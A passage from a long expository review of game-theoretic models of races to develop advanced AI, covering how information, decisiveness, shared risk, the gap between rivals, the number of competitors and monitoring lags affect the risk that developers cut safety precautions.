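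where the integral runs over every c up to x. It fails a simple check. Let μ shrink towards zero, so that all states have the same capability. There is then nothing to learn about anyone, and the three regimes should agree. At e = 1, the no-information formula and the tie formula both give s = 2/m, but the private formula gives about 1.39/m. At m = 5 that is a safety of 0.28, when it should be 0.40.

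The private formula adds luck to capabilities, but in the contest luck acts on performance. Performances lie closer together than capabilities, as in the 2013 model, so luck decides more races than the formula predicts, and a state gains less by cutting safety.

In the correct equilibrium, each capability has a safety level at which a small cut in safety gains the state exactly as much as it loses, averaged over every rival it might face. These levels have to be solved for numerically. The published figures in this table come from *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft that uses the article's private-information formula.

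| Decisiveness (m) | None | Private, by the published formula | Private, solved numerically | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | about 23% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | about 38% | 47% |
| Infinite | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

Under the published formula, public information is safer than private information at m = 4 and riskier at m = 7. In the numerical solution, private information is safer at both values. Luck lowers the risk whether information is public or private, but at these values it lowers the risk more when information is private.

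Public information can still be the safer of the two when enmity is low and the range of capabilities is narrow, as the 2013 formulas already showed without including luck. When m is infinite and μ is at least 1 + e, public information is riskier if μ > ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e). The article misprints (e + 1)² as (e + 1)³, which raises the threshold at e = 0.5 from 1.67 to 2.42.

The argument that openness calms a race is therefore weaker than the article suggests. Luck makes a close race much less dangerous than in the 2013 model, but a government can't rely on luck alone to make publishing its capabilities safer than keeping them secret.

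### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the 2013 model, only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by setting overall safety to γ times the winner's safety plus (1 − γ) times the loser's. At γ = 1 only the winner's safety matters, and at γ = 0.5 the two count equally. The loser's safety can matter because a state that is behind might run dangerous tests of its own before or after the leader succeeds.

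Sharing the risk changes states' choices in two ways. The first is shirking, as with carbon emissions, where each country pays the full cost of its own cuts and gets only part of the benefit. If a state wins, only a fraction γ of its own care protects it. The rest protects it only if the rival wins, an outcome it values less. When information is absent, this multiplies the equilibrium safety by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)

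and the same reasoning applies to a known tie. At e = 0.8 and m = 5, moving from γ = 1 to γ = 0.5 cuts safety in a tie from 0.5 to 0.3, and the risk rises from 50% to 70%. The effect can be much larger. With no information, at μ = 1.44, e = 0.9 and m = 7, the risk goes from 7% to 49%.

The other change gives a state that expects to lose a reason to be careful, because its carelessness could spoil a rival's otherwise safe victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that shirking outweighs this effect in all three regimes. In their example of laggards taking full precautions, γ has to be below (1 − 2e)/(2 − e), which is less than a half whenever enmity, e, is above zero. The loser's precautions would therefore have to matter more than the winner's.

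The right value of γ for AI depends on how the technology arrives. Emery and colleagues suggest that γ would be close to 1 if one developer suddenly found the crucial algorithm and the others could copy a safe version of it. If progress were gradual, the laggards would also have powerful systems by the end of the race, and each developer's precautions would count about equally. In the main version of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of a leading country and a follower six months behind, the dangerous period ends when the first country reaches the final milestone. In the alternative version, each country's programme keeps adding risk until that country reaches the milestone. AI progress currently looks more gradual, with several developers a few months apart, so a model in which the loser is harmless probably understates the danger.

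If the losers' precautions matter, Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend shifting attention from the weakest developers to the strongest, who have the most to gain by shirking. Sharing safety knowledge with the leader would help, but it could only be part of the answer because the losers' precautions would still count.

### Who is racing

The article also lets states differ in how bad they consider a disaster. It assumes that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, based on evidence that democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. Risk is then higher when more of the racers are autocracies, and it also rises in a mixed race, because a democracy facing a careless rival takes fewer precautions than it would against another democracy.

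The result doesn't depend on the debatable assumption about regimes. Any difference in how much rivals fear a disaster, including a difference between two companies in the same country, leads the careful competitor to lower its standards in response to the careless one.

### What the model leaves out

Emery-Xu and colleagues take the information regime as given, so states in their model can't choose what others know about them. They leave to later work when a state would reveal its capabilities, hide them or spy on a rival. They mention that spying probably gave the Soviet Union the atomic bomb a year or two earlier. That kind of spying changes capabilities as well as knowledge, and the model has no way to connect the two.

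In the model, decisiveness is also fixed and known to both states. In practice, the states may disagree about it. A state that thinks a rise in performance gains little might still cut its precautions if it believes, even mistakenly, that its rival disagrees.

The model also fixes budgets, on the grounds that technology races are usually too short for states to raise their military spending by much. This is hard to apply to AI companies, which can raise money quickly. In an August 2023 draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues noted that the model also assumes every unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount. If the first precautions reduced performance only a little and the last ones reduced it a lot, states would choose more safety than the model predicts. The draft adds that uncertainty about whether safety research works would lead a risk-averse state to choose less.

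Their EA Forum summary ends by warning readers not to change their minds too much because of any one model, "including our own!" The warning was a good one, because the private formula fails when all capabilities are equal.

### How decisive is the race to advanced AI?

Decisiveness probably changes as a technology matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much an extra year of effort would achieve. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long the remaining work would take. It then increased its spending enormously, and went ahead with the first test in 1945 although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This sequence fits the model, though decisiveness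 alone can't explain it, since the country was also at war and feared a German bomb.

Emery and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. If advanced AI comes from training known kinds of model with more computing power, then whoever has the most can be fairly sure of getting there first, and m is high. If it depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, m is low. They conclude that developers have less reason to sacrifice safety for a small lead when they can't tell what will produce the breakthrough, even though people often fear sudden, unpredictable breakthroughs.

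The value of m is harder to estimate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses a logistic contest in which the advantage comes from arriving earlier, measured in months. It sets the advantage at 0.075 per month, so a year's head start multiplies a company's odds of winning by 2.5. At that value, a company six to nine months ahead of its only rival would have a 61% to 66% chance of winning. The value was chosen to make three competing companies each spend half of their computing power on research, which is the speed the paper assumes for a race, and was not estimated from the results of past contests.

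The results are sensitive to how decisive the contest is. With the standard setting, the companies pass through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the contest is half as decisive, they take 29 months and the risk is 49%. If it is twice as decisive, they take 15 months and the risk is 81%.

Full precautions lower performance by one unit, so if they delay a company by T months, the monthly figure gives an m of about 0.075 × T. In the same paper, a rule binding on all companies would stretch the dangerous period by 51 months. If full precautions caused a delay that long, m would be about 3.8, and a known tie at e = 0.8 would carry a risk of about 35%. If the delay were only a year, m would be 0.9 and tied rivals would take full precautions.

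These values are low partly because the prize in the paper is commercial leadership, which a company can lose when customers switch to a better model. A race to a system that speeds up its own improvement could be far more decisive. Roussel and colleagues, whose model concerns superintelligence, use uncertainty settings equivalent to an m of 10 or 5 in their charts. They find that lowering m from 10 to 5 widens the range of conditions in which a state would rather pause than race.

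Another approach would be to look at how often the leading developer was still ahead a year later. A lead can last either because m is high or because the capability gap is large, so the fact that Chinese models have trailed American ones on Epoch AI's index since 2023 doesn't show that leads are decisive. Comparing developers with similar resources would help, though there are few such pairs. Even then, intermediate models may not be a good guide to who wins the final prize.

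Developers' choices depend on what they believe m to be, and those beliefs are easier to measure than m itself. Regular surveys could record when researchers expect particular milestones and how sure they are. If their answers converged, as estimates for the bomb did by 1942, that would suggest they think a small lead counts for more, which by this model is a reason to expect them to cut corners in a close race.

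## When everyone knows the gap: is a close race more dangerous than a lopsided one?

In the 2013 model, the leader's safety is Δ/e, so a wide gap that everyone can see is always at least as safe as a narrow one. A follower that is too far behind can do nothing useful, so the leader can be careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets the follower deploy an immature version of the technology and hope to win before the leader finishes. A race with a clear leader can then be more dangerous than a tie, provided the two sides are hostile enough and the follower's technology is good enough to have a chance.

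### A follower with a shot at winning

In the model, two states race to make a new technology work, such as an AI weapon, and the first to succeed gains a lasting advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both states can see both levels. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version its knowledge allows, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the end of the period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up one level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and wins at once, without danger.

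Below level 3, a deployment can win the race, cause a disaster that hits both states, or achieve nothing. The probabilities here come from a case that Stafford and colleagues chart, and the weaker technology's effectiveness is set within the range they plot.

| Knowledge level | Version deployed | Wins | Causes a disaster | Achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 (its best) | 3% | 11% | 86% |
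| 2 | Level 1 (held back) | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| 2 | Level 2 (its best) | 14% | 11% | 75% |

If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the more powerful version goes first, and a coin toss decides the order if the versions match. The other state goes only if the first attempt achieves nothing. The chance of moving up a level is 1% per period, so reaching mastery takes a long time.

The winner scores 0, the loser −e, and both score −1 in a disaster. These are the earlier models' payoffs minus 1. In equilibrium, each state's choice depends only on the two current knowledge levels. Where several equilibria exist, Stafford and colleagues use the one with the least risk, so their figures apply to rivals who coordinate as well as they can.

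Suppose the leader is at level 2 and deploys the held-back version every period, while the laggard is at level 1. At an enmity of e = 0.9, a laggard that waits expects a score of about −0.88, because it will almost certainly lose. Deploying gives it a 3% chance of gaining 0.88 and an 11% chance of losing another 0.12. The expected gain of 0.026 exceeds the expected loss of 0.013, so it deploys, although a disaster is almost four times as likely as a win. At e = 0.5, waiting is worth −0.52. The expected gain from deploying is then 0.016 and the expected loss is 0.053, so the laggard waits. It switches from waiting to deploying when enmity rises above about 0.79.

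Solving the model at these settings gives the chance that the race ends in disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Leader at level 2, laggard at level 1 | Both at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% |

At e = 0.1, both states wait for mastery. At 0.15, the leader still waits while it is ahead, but both states deploy the held-back version if the laggard catches up, so a tie is twice as dangerous as a gap. At 0.5, the leader deploys the held-back version whether it is ahead or tied, and the gap hardly matters. At 0.9, the laggard gambles, and a gap is six times as risky as a tie. If the laggard caught up, it could have the same chance of ending the race while facing a 1% risk of disaster per attempt instead of 11%.

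By contrast, a laggard whose best attempt would win only 1% of the time, with the same 11% risk of disaster, would wait at any enmity below about 0.94. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace. Runners who are far behind give up, and runners who are neck and neck have a fair chance without cheating, so runners a little way behind are the most tempted to cheat. The danger is therefore greatest when the gap is moderate, and a laggard that advances from hopeless to moderately behind makes the race more dangerous.

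They prove this pattern only for certain combinations of risk and speed of progress, but they also found it numerically over a wide range of other values. It also holds when a disaster hurts only the state that caused it. In a version where even level 3 carries risk, a two-level gap is more dangerous than a one-level gap or a tie if enmity is high and the laggard's technology works well. In all versions, raising enmity never makes the race safer.

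### Safety knowledge that backfires

In the model, an outsider who responds to a dangerous gap by giving both states better safety research can raise the risk, because a state that was holding back its most powerful version may now decide it is safe enough to use.

Stafford and colleagues illustrate this with a race in which attempts succeed more often, progress is faster and e = 0.3. If the most powerful version has a 22% chance of causing a disaster, both states avoid it, and the overall risk with one state ahead is about 4%. If safety research cuts that chance to 16%, both states use their most powerful versions at every stage, and the overall risk rises to about 17%. Further improvements then lower the risk. At high enmity the states are already using their riskiest versions, so safety research is more likely to help.

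In the model, outsiders can make a dangerous gap safer either by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard stops trying. Stafford and colleagues caution against doing either as a general policy and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards of being first are high, such a bargain can hold only for some sizes of gap.

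### Why followers in patent races give up

Economists who studied patent races in the 1980s mostly found that laggards quit. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a tiny head start can drive a rival out. In their model, a patent is worth pursuing for one firm but not for two that both keep going until the discovery. The firm with more experience will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. The follower can see that it will have to quit then, so it quits now and saves the money, even if its chance of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's.

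The result changes if the follower can leapfrog, or overtake the leader in accumulated progress. In another of their models, firms advance one or two steps per period and see each other's position only after the period ends. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 4 and two steps cost 10. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader takes one step and the follower takes two, they finish together and each has a 50% chance of winning the patent. In equilibrium, the leader takes two steps 80% of the time to prevent this, and the follower quits 88% of the time. A follower two or more steps behind always quits, and the leader then slows to one step per period. If the firms are level, both take two steps.

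In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Harris and Vickers similarly found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. When they added uncertainty about progress in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader worked harder than the follower, and both worked harder as the gap narrowed. Grossman and Shapiro also found, in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), that both firms step up their research if the follower catches up. If working harder means taking fewer precautions, these results fit the 2013 model's conclusion that a close race is dangerous. One exception is a 2004 model by Johannes Hörner. According to the summary in *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019), firms in Hörner's model invest most when they are far ahead or well behind.

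Quitting makes sense in a patent race because it saves the cost of further research, and a firm that has quit loses nothing more when its rival wins. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state spends nothing to keep competing, and it suffers the full harm of its rival's victory even if it quits. It therefore has no reason to quit and, when enmity is high, a strong reason to gamble.

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models both close and lopsided races. Firms pay to stay in the contest and choose between steady progress and a risky method that might speed them up or set them back. A follower uses the risky method even if it is slower on average, because steady work would never close the gap. It quits once the gap reaches a certain size, which grows without limit as the prize rises relative to the cost of competing. If the risky method is moderately good on average, the leader also adopts it when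 the follower is close to quitting, to push the follower out.

In Liu's model, a firm that gambles risks only its own progress. But if some of those gambles could also cause a shared disaster, a bigger prize would widen the range of gaps at which a follower is dangerous. An AI company that expects the winner to dominate the world economy may never fall far enough behind to quit.

### When a contest organiser should reveal a lead

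A contest organiser can choose whether to publish the gap. Bimpikis and colleagues study an organiser who wants an invention completed quickly, as Netflix did when it offered a prize for improving its film recommendations. Two contestants must each complete a preliminary stage and then a final one, and nobody knows at the start whether the preliminary stage is possible.

If the organiser announces that one contestant has finished the preliminary stage, the other learns that the goal is achievable, which encourages it, and that it is behind, which discourages it. At settings like those in the paper's plots, the final prize must be about 50% larger to keep the laggard working than to keep the leader working.

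A live leaderboard has another drawback for the organiser because, while it shows no progress, contestants can see that their rival is failing too and lose hope sooner. With equal budgets and a final prize big enough to keep laggards in, success is less likely with a leaderboard than with silence, but it comes sooner when it happens. Bimpikis and colleagues found that a silent period followed by disclosure beats a leaderboard, and that it also beats complete silence if the final stage is slow and the goal looked doubtful at the start.

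These results suggest that publishing a lead would slow the race if everyone already knows that the goal is achievable and the laggard can save money by quitting. If the laggard had doubted that the technology was possible, the same announcement could make it work harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the contest model for the idea that a state far behind may concede and so lower the risk. But contestants in that model give up to save effort, and the model includes no shared disaster for them to avoid.

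### Adding competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competitors affects the risk in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Beyond a critical number, the firms race even though each expects AGI's arrival to leave it worse off.

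A stripped-down race shows how this can happen. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 0, and a catastrophe −1 to everyone. A firm that puts a share w of its resources into speed has a chance w of causing a catastrophe if it arrives first. A firm that spent everything on speed would take ten years on average, and rewards lose 10% of their value with each year of delay. For n firms, the gain from slightly more speed equals the loss when

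ρ(1 − 4w) + (n − 1)w = (3n − 1)w²

where ρ is the discount rate divided by the arrival rate of a firm that spends everything on speed. Here ρ is 1, and it falls to 0.1 if every firm has ten times the resources.

| Firms (n) | Risk of catastrophe | Each firm's expected score when AGI arrives | Risk with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0.55 | 14% |
| 2 | 24% | 0.14 | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
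| 5 | 27% | −0.12 | 28% |
| 10 | 29% | −0.22 | 31% |

The critical number here is three. With five firms racing, each expects to lose 0.12. If one quit, the other four would still race, with a 26% risk of catastrophe. The firm that quit would expect to lose 0.26, because it would share the danger without any chance of the prize. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, suggests that this helps explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology while investing billions in it. In *The Suicide Region* (2025), a financial model of the same race, rivals stop only if each has to bear its own losses from ruin.

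Extra resources lower the risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raise it when there are more, because they bring the end of the race nearer. With two firms, staying in the race has positive value, and a nearer finish increases that value, so a firm has less reason to take a higher risk for a quick win. With five firms, staying in has negative value, and a nearer finish makes it more negative, so a quick win becomes more attractive. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources bring AGI sooner for any number of firms. A cap on computing power would therefore delay AGI in either case, but with few firms it could make the AGI that eventually arrives more dangerous.

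In the simplified race, the critical number of firms is 2 plus the value of winning divided by the harm of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, the critical number is 2.1, so a third firm is enough to exceed it. The exact formula depends on the model's simple link between speed and danger, but for anyone who fears extinction, the critical number is probably small.

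An extra competitor can make the race safer if it is more careful than the others. According to UChicago Harris, a government-backed project that put safety ahead of speed could lead private firms to be more careful too. A government project that tried to win regardless of the risks would have the opposite effect.

Polborn (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, a year before co-writing the AGI paper. In this earlier model, two competitors are the worst case, and adding more reduces recklessness. Each competitor develops its own version of a technology, and a catastrophe occurs if anyone exceeds an unknown safe limit. The limit is the same for all, so another developer at the same level of restraint adds no danger. It also makes each developer less likely to win by loosening its restraints a little, which reduces the temptation to do so.

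Polborn's condition for equilibrium supports that conclusion only if the value of winning is less than the harm of a catastrophe, that is, if enmity is below 0.5. Above 0.5, three competitors are more reckless than two. The earlier model also leaves out the race to arrive first and the fixed pool of resources, both of which push firms to move faster as their number grows. The 2026 result is the better guide when firms are racing for a single breakthrough.

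Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm may hold back instead of rushing, so that it can learn from its rival's deployment. Firms are more likely to rush when their technologies are more alike. Two developers with near-identical systems could therefore be under more pressure to rush than two that are equally capable but use different methods.

### The deciding assumption

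Whether a close race is more dangerous depends on what decides the winner. If the best performer wins, a small cut in precautions changes the odds most when rivals are level, so a close race is more dangerous. A distant follower has almost no chance of winning, so a wide gap is safer, especially if the follower can save money by quitting.

Stafford and colleagues assume that any working system can win, whoever builds it, so a follower keeps some chance however far ahead the leader is. They regard this assumption as crucial. The follower gambles if its loss from waiting, divided by the harm of a disaster, exceeds d/(d + w), where d is the chance that its attempt causes a disaster and w is now the chance that it wins. In the worked case, this threshold is 11/14, or 79%. Under this assumption, a closer race is less dangerous because a follower that catches up can win more safely.

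A contest for customers, in which buyers switch to the better product, is closer to the first kind of race. A race to an AI that can rapidly improve itself could be closer to the second, because a follower might turn on a system that is good enough while the leader is still testing a better one. In that race, a developer a few months behind is more dangerous than one several years behind, and the danger depends mainly on how much that developer fears losing.

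## Agreeing to slow down when rivals' progress is hidden

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that such a deal would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask what a deal would need. Developers in the models so far couldn't make one because they either chose once or reacted only to each other's position, so none could offer to slow down in return for a rival doing the same.

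### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a second model by the same two economists, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. A firm at speed 1 is racing, and a firm at speed 0 has paused. Capability here means the progress a firm has made so far, whereas in the static models it means how fast the firm could go. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and institutions' preparations, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. A firm paces by developing at speed g, which keeps it level with the threshold.

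Disaster can't happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either passes it, disaster can happen at any time, at a rate (the hazard) that depends on how far the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

A firm earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The parameter α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is greater than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

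In this example, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, and the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold. The unit of time is arbitrary. The two firms both start exactly at the threshold, and each outcome is valued in multiples of a firm's starting profit rate.

| What the firms do | Growth rate of profit | Hazard | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | g(α − β) = 0.5 | 0 | 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 |
| Both race | α − β = 1 | 0.9 | 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345 |
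| One races, the other paces forever | α − gβ = 1.5 for the racer | 0.9 | 1/(3 − 1.5 + 0.9) = 0.417 for the racer |

Pacing together (first row) beats racing together (second row) when the hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here. Racing against a rival that never responds (third row) beats pacing together when the hazard is below (1 − g)α, which is 1 here. These are Fudenberg and Koh's two cutoffs. If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, they use an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same.

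Below the lower cutoff, firms race. Either one can guarantee itself at least the value of mutual racing by racing, whatever its rival does, so it has no reason to keep to a deal that is worth less. Between the cutoffs, mutual racing and mutual pacing are both equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down alone while level with a racing rival doesn't lower the risk, because the rival still pushes the frontier up. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium, but always racing is not. A firm with a lead would gain by slowing to the safe pace for a while, even against a rival that never slows, because the leader alone sets the risk.

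Firms therefore find it easier to agree to slow down when the technology is more dangerous. When the hazard is low, they race because they count only their own profits and discount distant ones, even though a constant hazard that never ends makes disaster certain eventually. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

Faster safety progress helps too. At g = 0.8 the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so the hazard of 0.9 would be well above both, and a policy of always racing couldn't last. Faster safety research makes racing less dangerous, but it also reduces the growth a firm gives up by pacing, and in this model the second effect is larger.

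### When the leader lets the follower catch up

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy also covers firms that start at different levels. The follower races until it catches up, and the leader decides whether to wait. Once the firms are level, they pace together, provided they are not too far above the safety threshold.

Suppose the leader is at the threshold and 0.1 ahead of the follower. If the leader paces, the follower catches up in 0.2 units of time. Waiting is worth 0.370 to the leader if both then pace, while racing is worth 0.345. If the leader expects the follower to keep racing after catching up, waiting is worth only 0.340, so the leader races from the start. The leader will therefore give up its advantage by waiting only if it trusts the follower to slow down afterwards.

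The leader also waits only if its lead is fairly small. At these values, the lead must be less than about 0.29, the point where the leader's profits are 2.4 times the follower's. With a larger lead, it races forever. A close race is therefore safer here, whereas in the 2013 model a wide, visible gap was safest. The follower's sprint is harmless because the model assumes that only the more advanced firm creates risk. That assumption would fail if a careless follower could cause a disaster of its own.

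Firms that have passed the threshold have little time to turn back. In this example, two level firms will pause and wait for safety only if they are within about 0.06 of the threshold, which means a wait of 0.12. Beyond that, both keep racing because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger.

### How long cheating can stay hidden

So far each firm has seen its rival's capability at every moment. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's new model stays internal for a time L, the monitoring lag, before its release brings in profit and reveals it to the rival. Each firm agrees to pace as long as everything it has seen is consistent with pacing, and to race forever once it sees anything else.

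A firm that cheats starts racing in secret. Its first faster-built model comes out after L. The rival sees it and starts racing as well, but the rival's response takes another L to reach the market. By then the cheat has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it never loses. The value of cheating is

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + exp(β(1 − g)L) ∫ exp(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds

where λ is the constant hazard and the second integral runs from L to infinity. The first part is what the cheat earns while its market lead grows, and the second is what it earns once the rival's response has arrived. With the example's numbers this becomes

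B(L) = 0.417 − 0.072 exp(−2.4L)

With no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as mutual racing, because the rival responds immediately. At L = 0.3 it is worth 0.382, still less than the 0.400 from pacing. It reaches 0.400 at L* = 0.61, the longest lag at which the deal holds. Repeating the calculation for other hazards shows how L* changes between the two cutoffs.

| Hazard | Value if both race | Value of cheating if the rival never responds | Longest lag at which pacing holds (L*) |
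|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.526 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any |

When the hazard is 1 or more, a firm that cheats does no better than one that paces, even if no rival ever responds, so the lag no longer matters.

No company discounts the future at 300% a year, so these lags don't translate directly into months. With more ordinary numbers, the discount rate is 30% a year, a year of racing multiplies a firm's profit by 2.7, a year of racing by its rival cuts that profit by 59%, and safety advances at half of full speed (r = 0.3, α = 1, β = 0.9, g = 0.5). L* is then about 5 months at a hazard of 0.1 a year, 15 months at 0.2 and 28 months at 0.3. Two firms with the same monitoring could therefore keep or break the same deal depending on how dangerous they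 think the technology is.

These are probably overestimates for AI, because the calculation assumes that a hidden model earns nothing, endangers nobody and doesn't help to build its successor. If firms use their best unreleased models to speed up their own research, a secret lead grows faster than (1 − g)L and cheating becomes worthwhile sooner. A hidden model might also cause a disaster before anyone outside knows it exists.

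A short lag makes a deal possible but doesn't guarantee one. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so pacing also requires each firm to expect the other to pace. The firms might also agree on something less safe than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that when r plus the hazard is less than α, as in the yearly example, firms that can watch each other without a lag have an equilibrium in which they take turns developing beyond the threshold and both earn more than they would by pacing.

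### Why seeing a rival now lowers the risk

In the 2013 model, where public knowledge made a close race more dangerous, everyone chose once, so a leader couldn't influence its rival's next move. In the pacing model, restraint is worthwhile because a firm that speeds up knows its rival will see this and respond, which the rival couldn't do if the change were hidden.

The two results also concern different kinds of knowledge. In the static models, developers learn each other's position in the race, while a pacing deal depends on learning whether a rival is going faster than it agreed to. A government could know that a rival laboratory is six months behind without knowing whether it sped up last week.

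Whether the dynamic result applies to AI depends on how the race ends. Profits in Fudenberg and Koh's model continue until a disaster, so rivals can always punish cheating later. If one developer could gain a permanent, decisive advantage within the monitoring lag, its rivals would find out too late to respond. The race would then be much like the static one, where knowing that a rival is close gives a developer a reason to cut corners. A pacing deal should therefore be easier to keep when developers think the decisive step is years away than when they think it is the next model.

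### Slow news and distrust

*Racing to Ruin* models restraint differently. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it can't restart. The hazard comes from developing the technology, not from having it, so the danger ends when the last firm stops.

If firms can immediately see each other stop, competition still makes them go further than they would without it. They stop, at the latest, when a firm would gain nothing by continuing even if its rival stayed where it was. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms stop at a technology level of 1.0 if they split the market equally whatever their capabilities, but can go as far as 3.5 if a better product wins a larger share.

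When news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stops first loses ground to a rival that doesn't yet know. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops, and disaster is certain. With a constant hazard λ and the same profit formula as before, that happens when the delay exceeds

(λ − α + β)/(rα)

At λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the limit on the news delay is 15 units of time. If the unit is a year, two rational firms facing such an extreme hazard could stop even with very poor monitoring. With news faster than this limit, they always stop eventually, although each would prefer the other to stop first. The expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

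Distrust is a bigger obstacle. If each firm thinks its rival may be a reckless type that never stops, they could still agree to stop on the same date, but each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Faster monitoring reduces the loss from waiting, so it can destroy the agreement. At the same values, a firm that thinks its rival has an 8% chance of being rational will join a simultaneous stop if news that a rival has stopped takes 2.3 units of time or longer on average. If the news takes between 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping first and relying on the rival to follow is worthwhile only if the news takes less than 0.56.

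Faster news of a rival's progress can remove the possibility of a joint stop, which is a narrow exception to the rule that more transparency helps. At these values, it applies only when each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7% and 12%. It could matter between governments that are each almost sure the other would exploit any pause.

### What a common rule would be worth

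Fudenberg and Koh show when restraint can last, but they don't estimate how much it would reduce risk. The economist Li Gan tries to estimate this reduction in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, the dangerous period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs compete for commercial leadership, and each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research.

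A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would lengthen the race from 18 months to 69 and lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. Slowing down helps because safety knowledge keeps accumulating, so the labs know better how to handle each capability level when they reach it. If safety knowledge didn't accumulate, slowing down would only prolong exposure to the risk, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs.

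To see why they race anyway, consider one more month of delay. Gan measures its benefit by how much it lowers cumulative hazard, the monthly hazards added up over the whole period. Under a common rule, the labs accept the month if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, which is the monthly discount rate. A racing lab needs

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, κ is the decisiveness of the contest per month and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, that is 0.083, or 33 times as much. The first term is 0.0075, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds. The second is 0.075, because every month of delay costs it some chance of winning the prize.

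Neither force alone produces such a fast race. If speed didn't affect who won the prize, the labs would take 55 months, with a 12% risk. If each lab counted all the hazard its own research adds but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33%.

The rule that gives 69 months is very strict, since it limits capability research to 0.06% of computing power. Labs would still finish because their stock of chips doubles every six months. Among rules that delay the finish by at most a year, the best gives 30 months and a 47% risk, and a government is more likely to accept a rule like that. The 75% figure is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, so it still helps, but there is much less to gain.

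If only one of the three labs adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals cut their shares only from 50% to 35%. The risk then falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as when the rule binds all three. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again, and would gain more if it could do so in secret.

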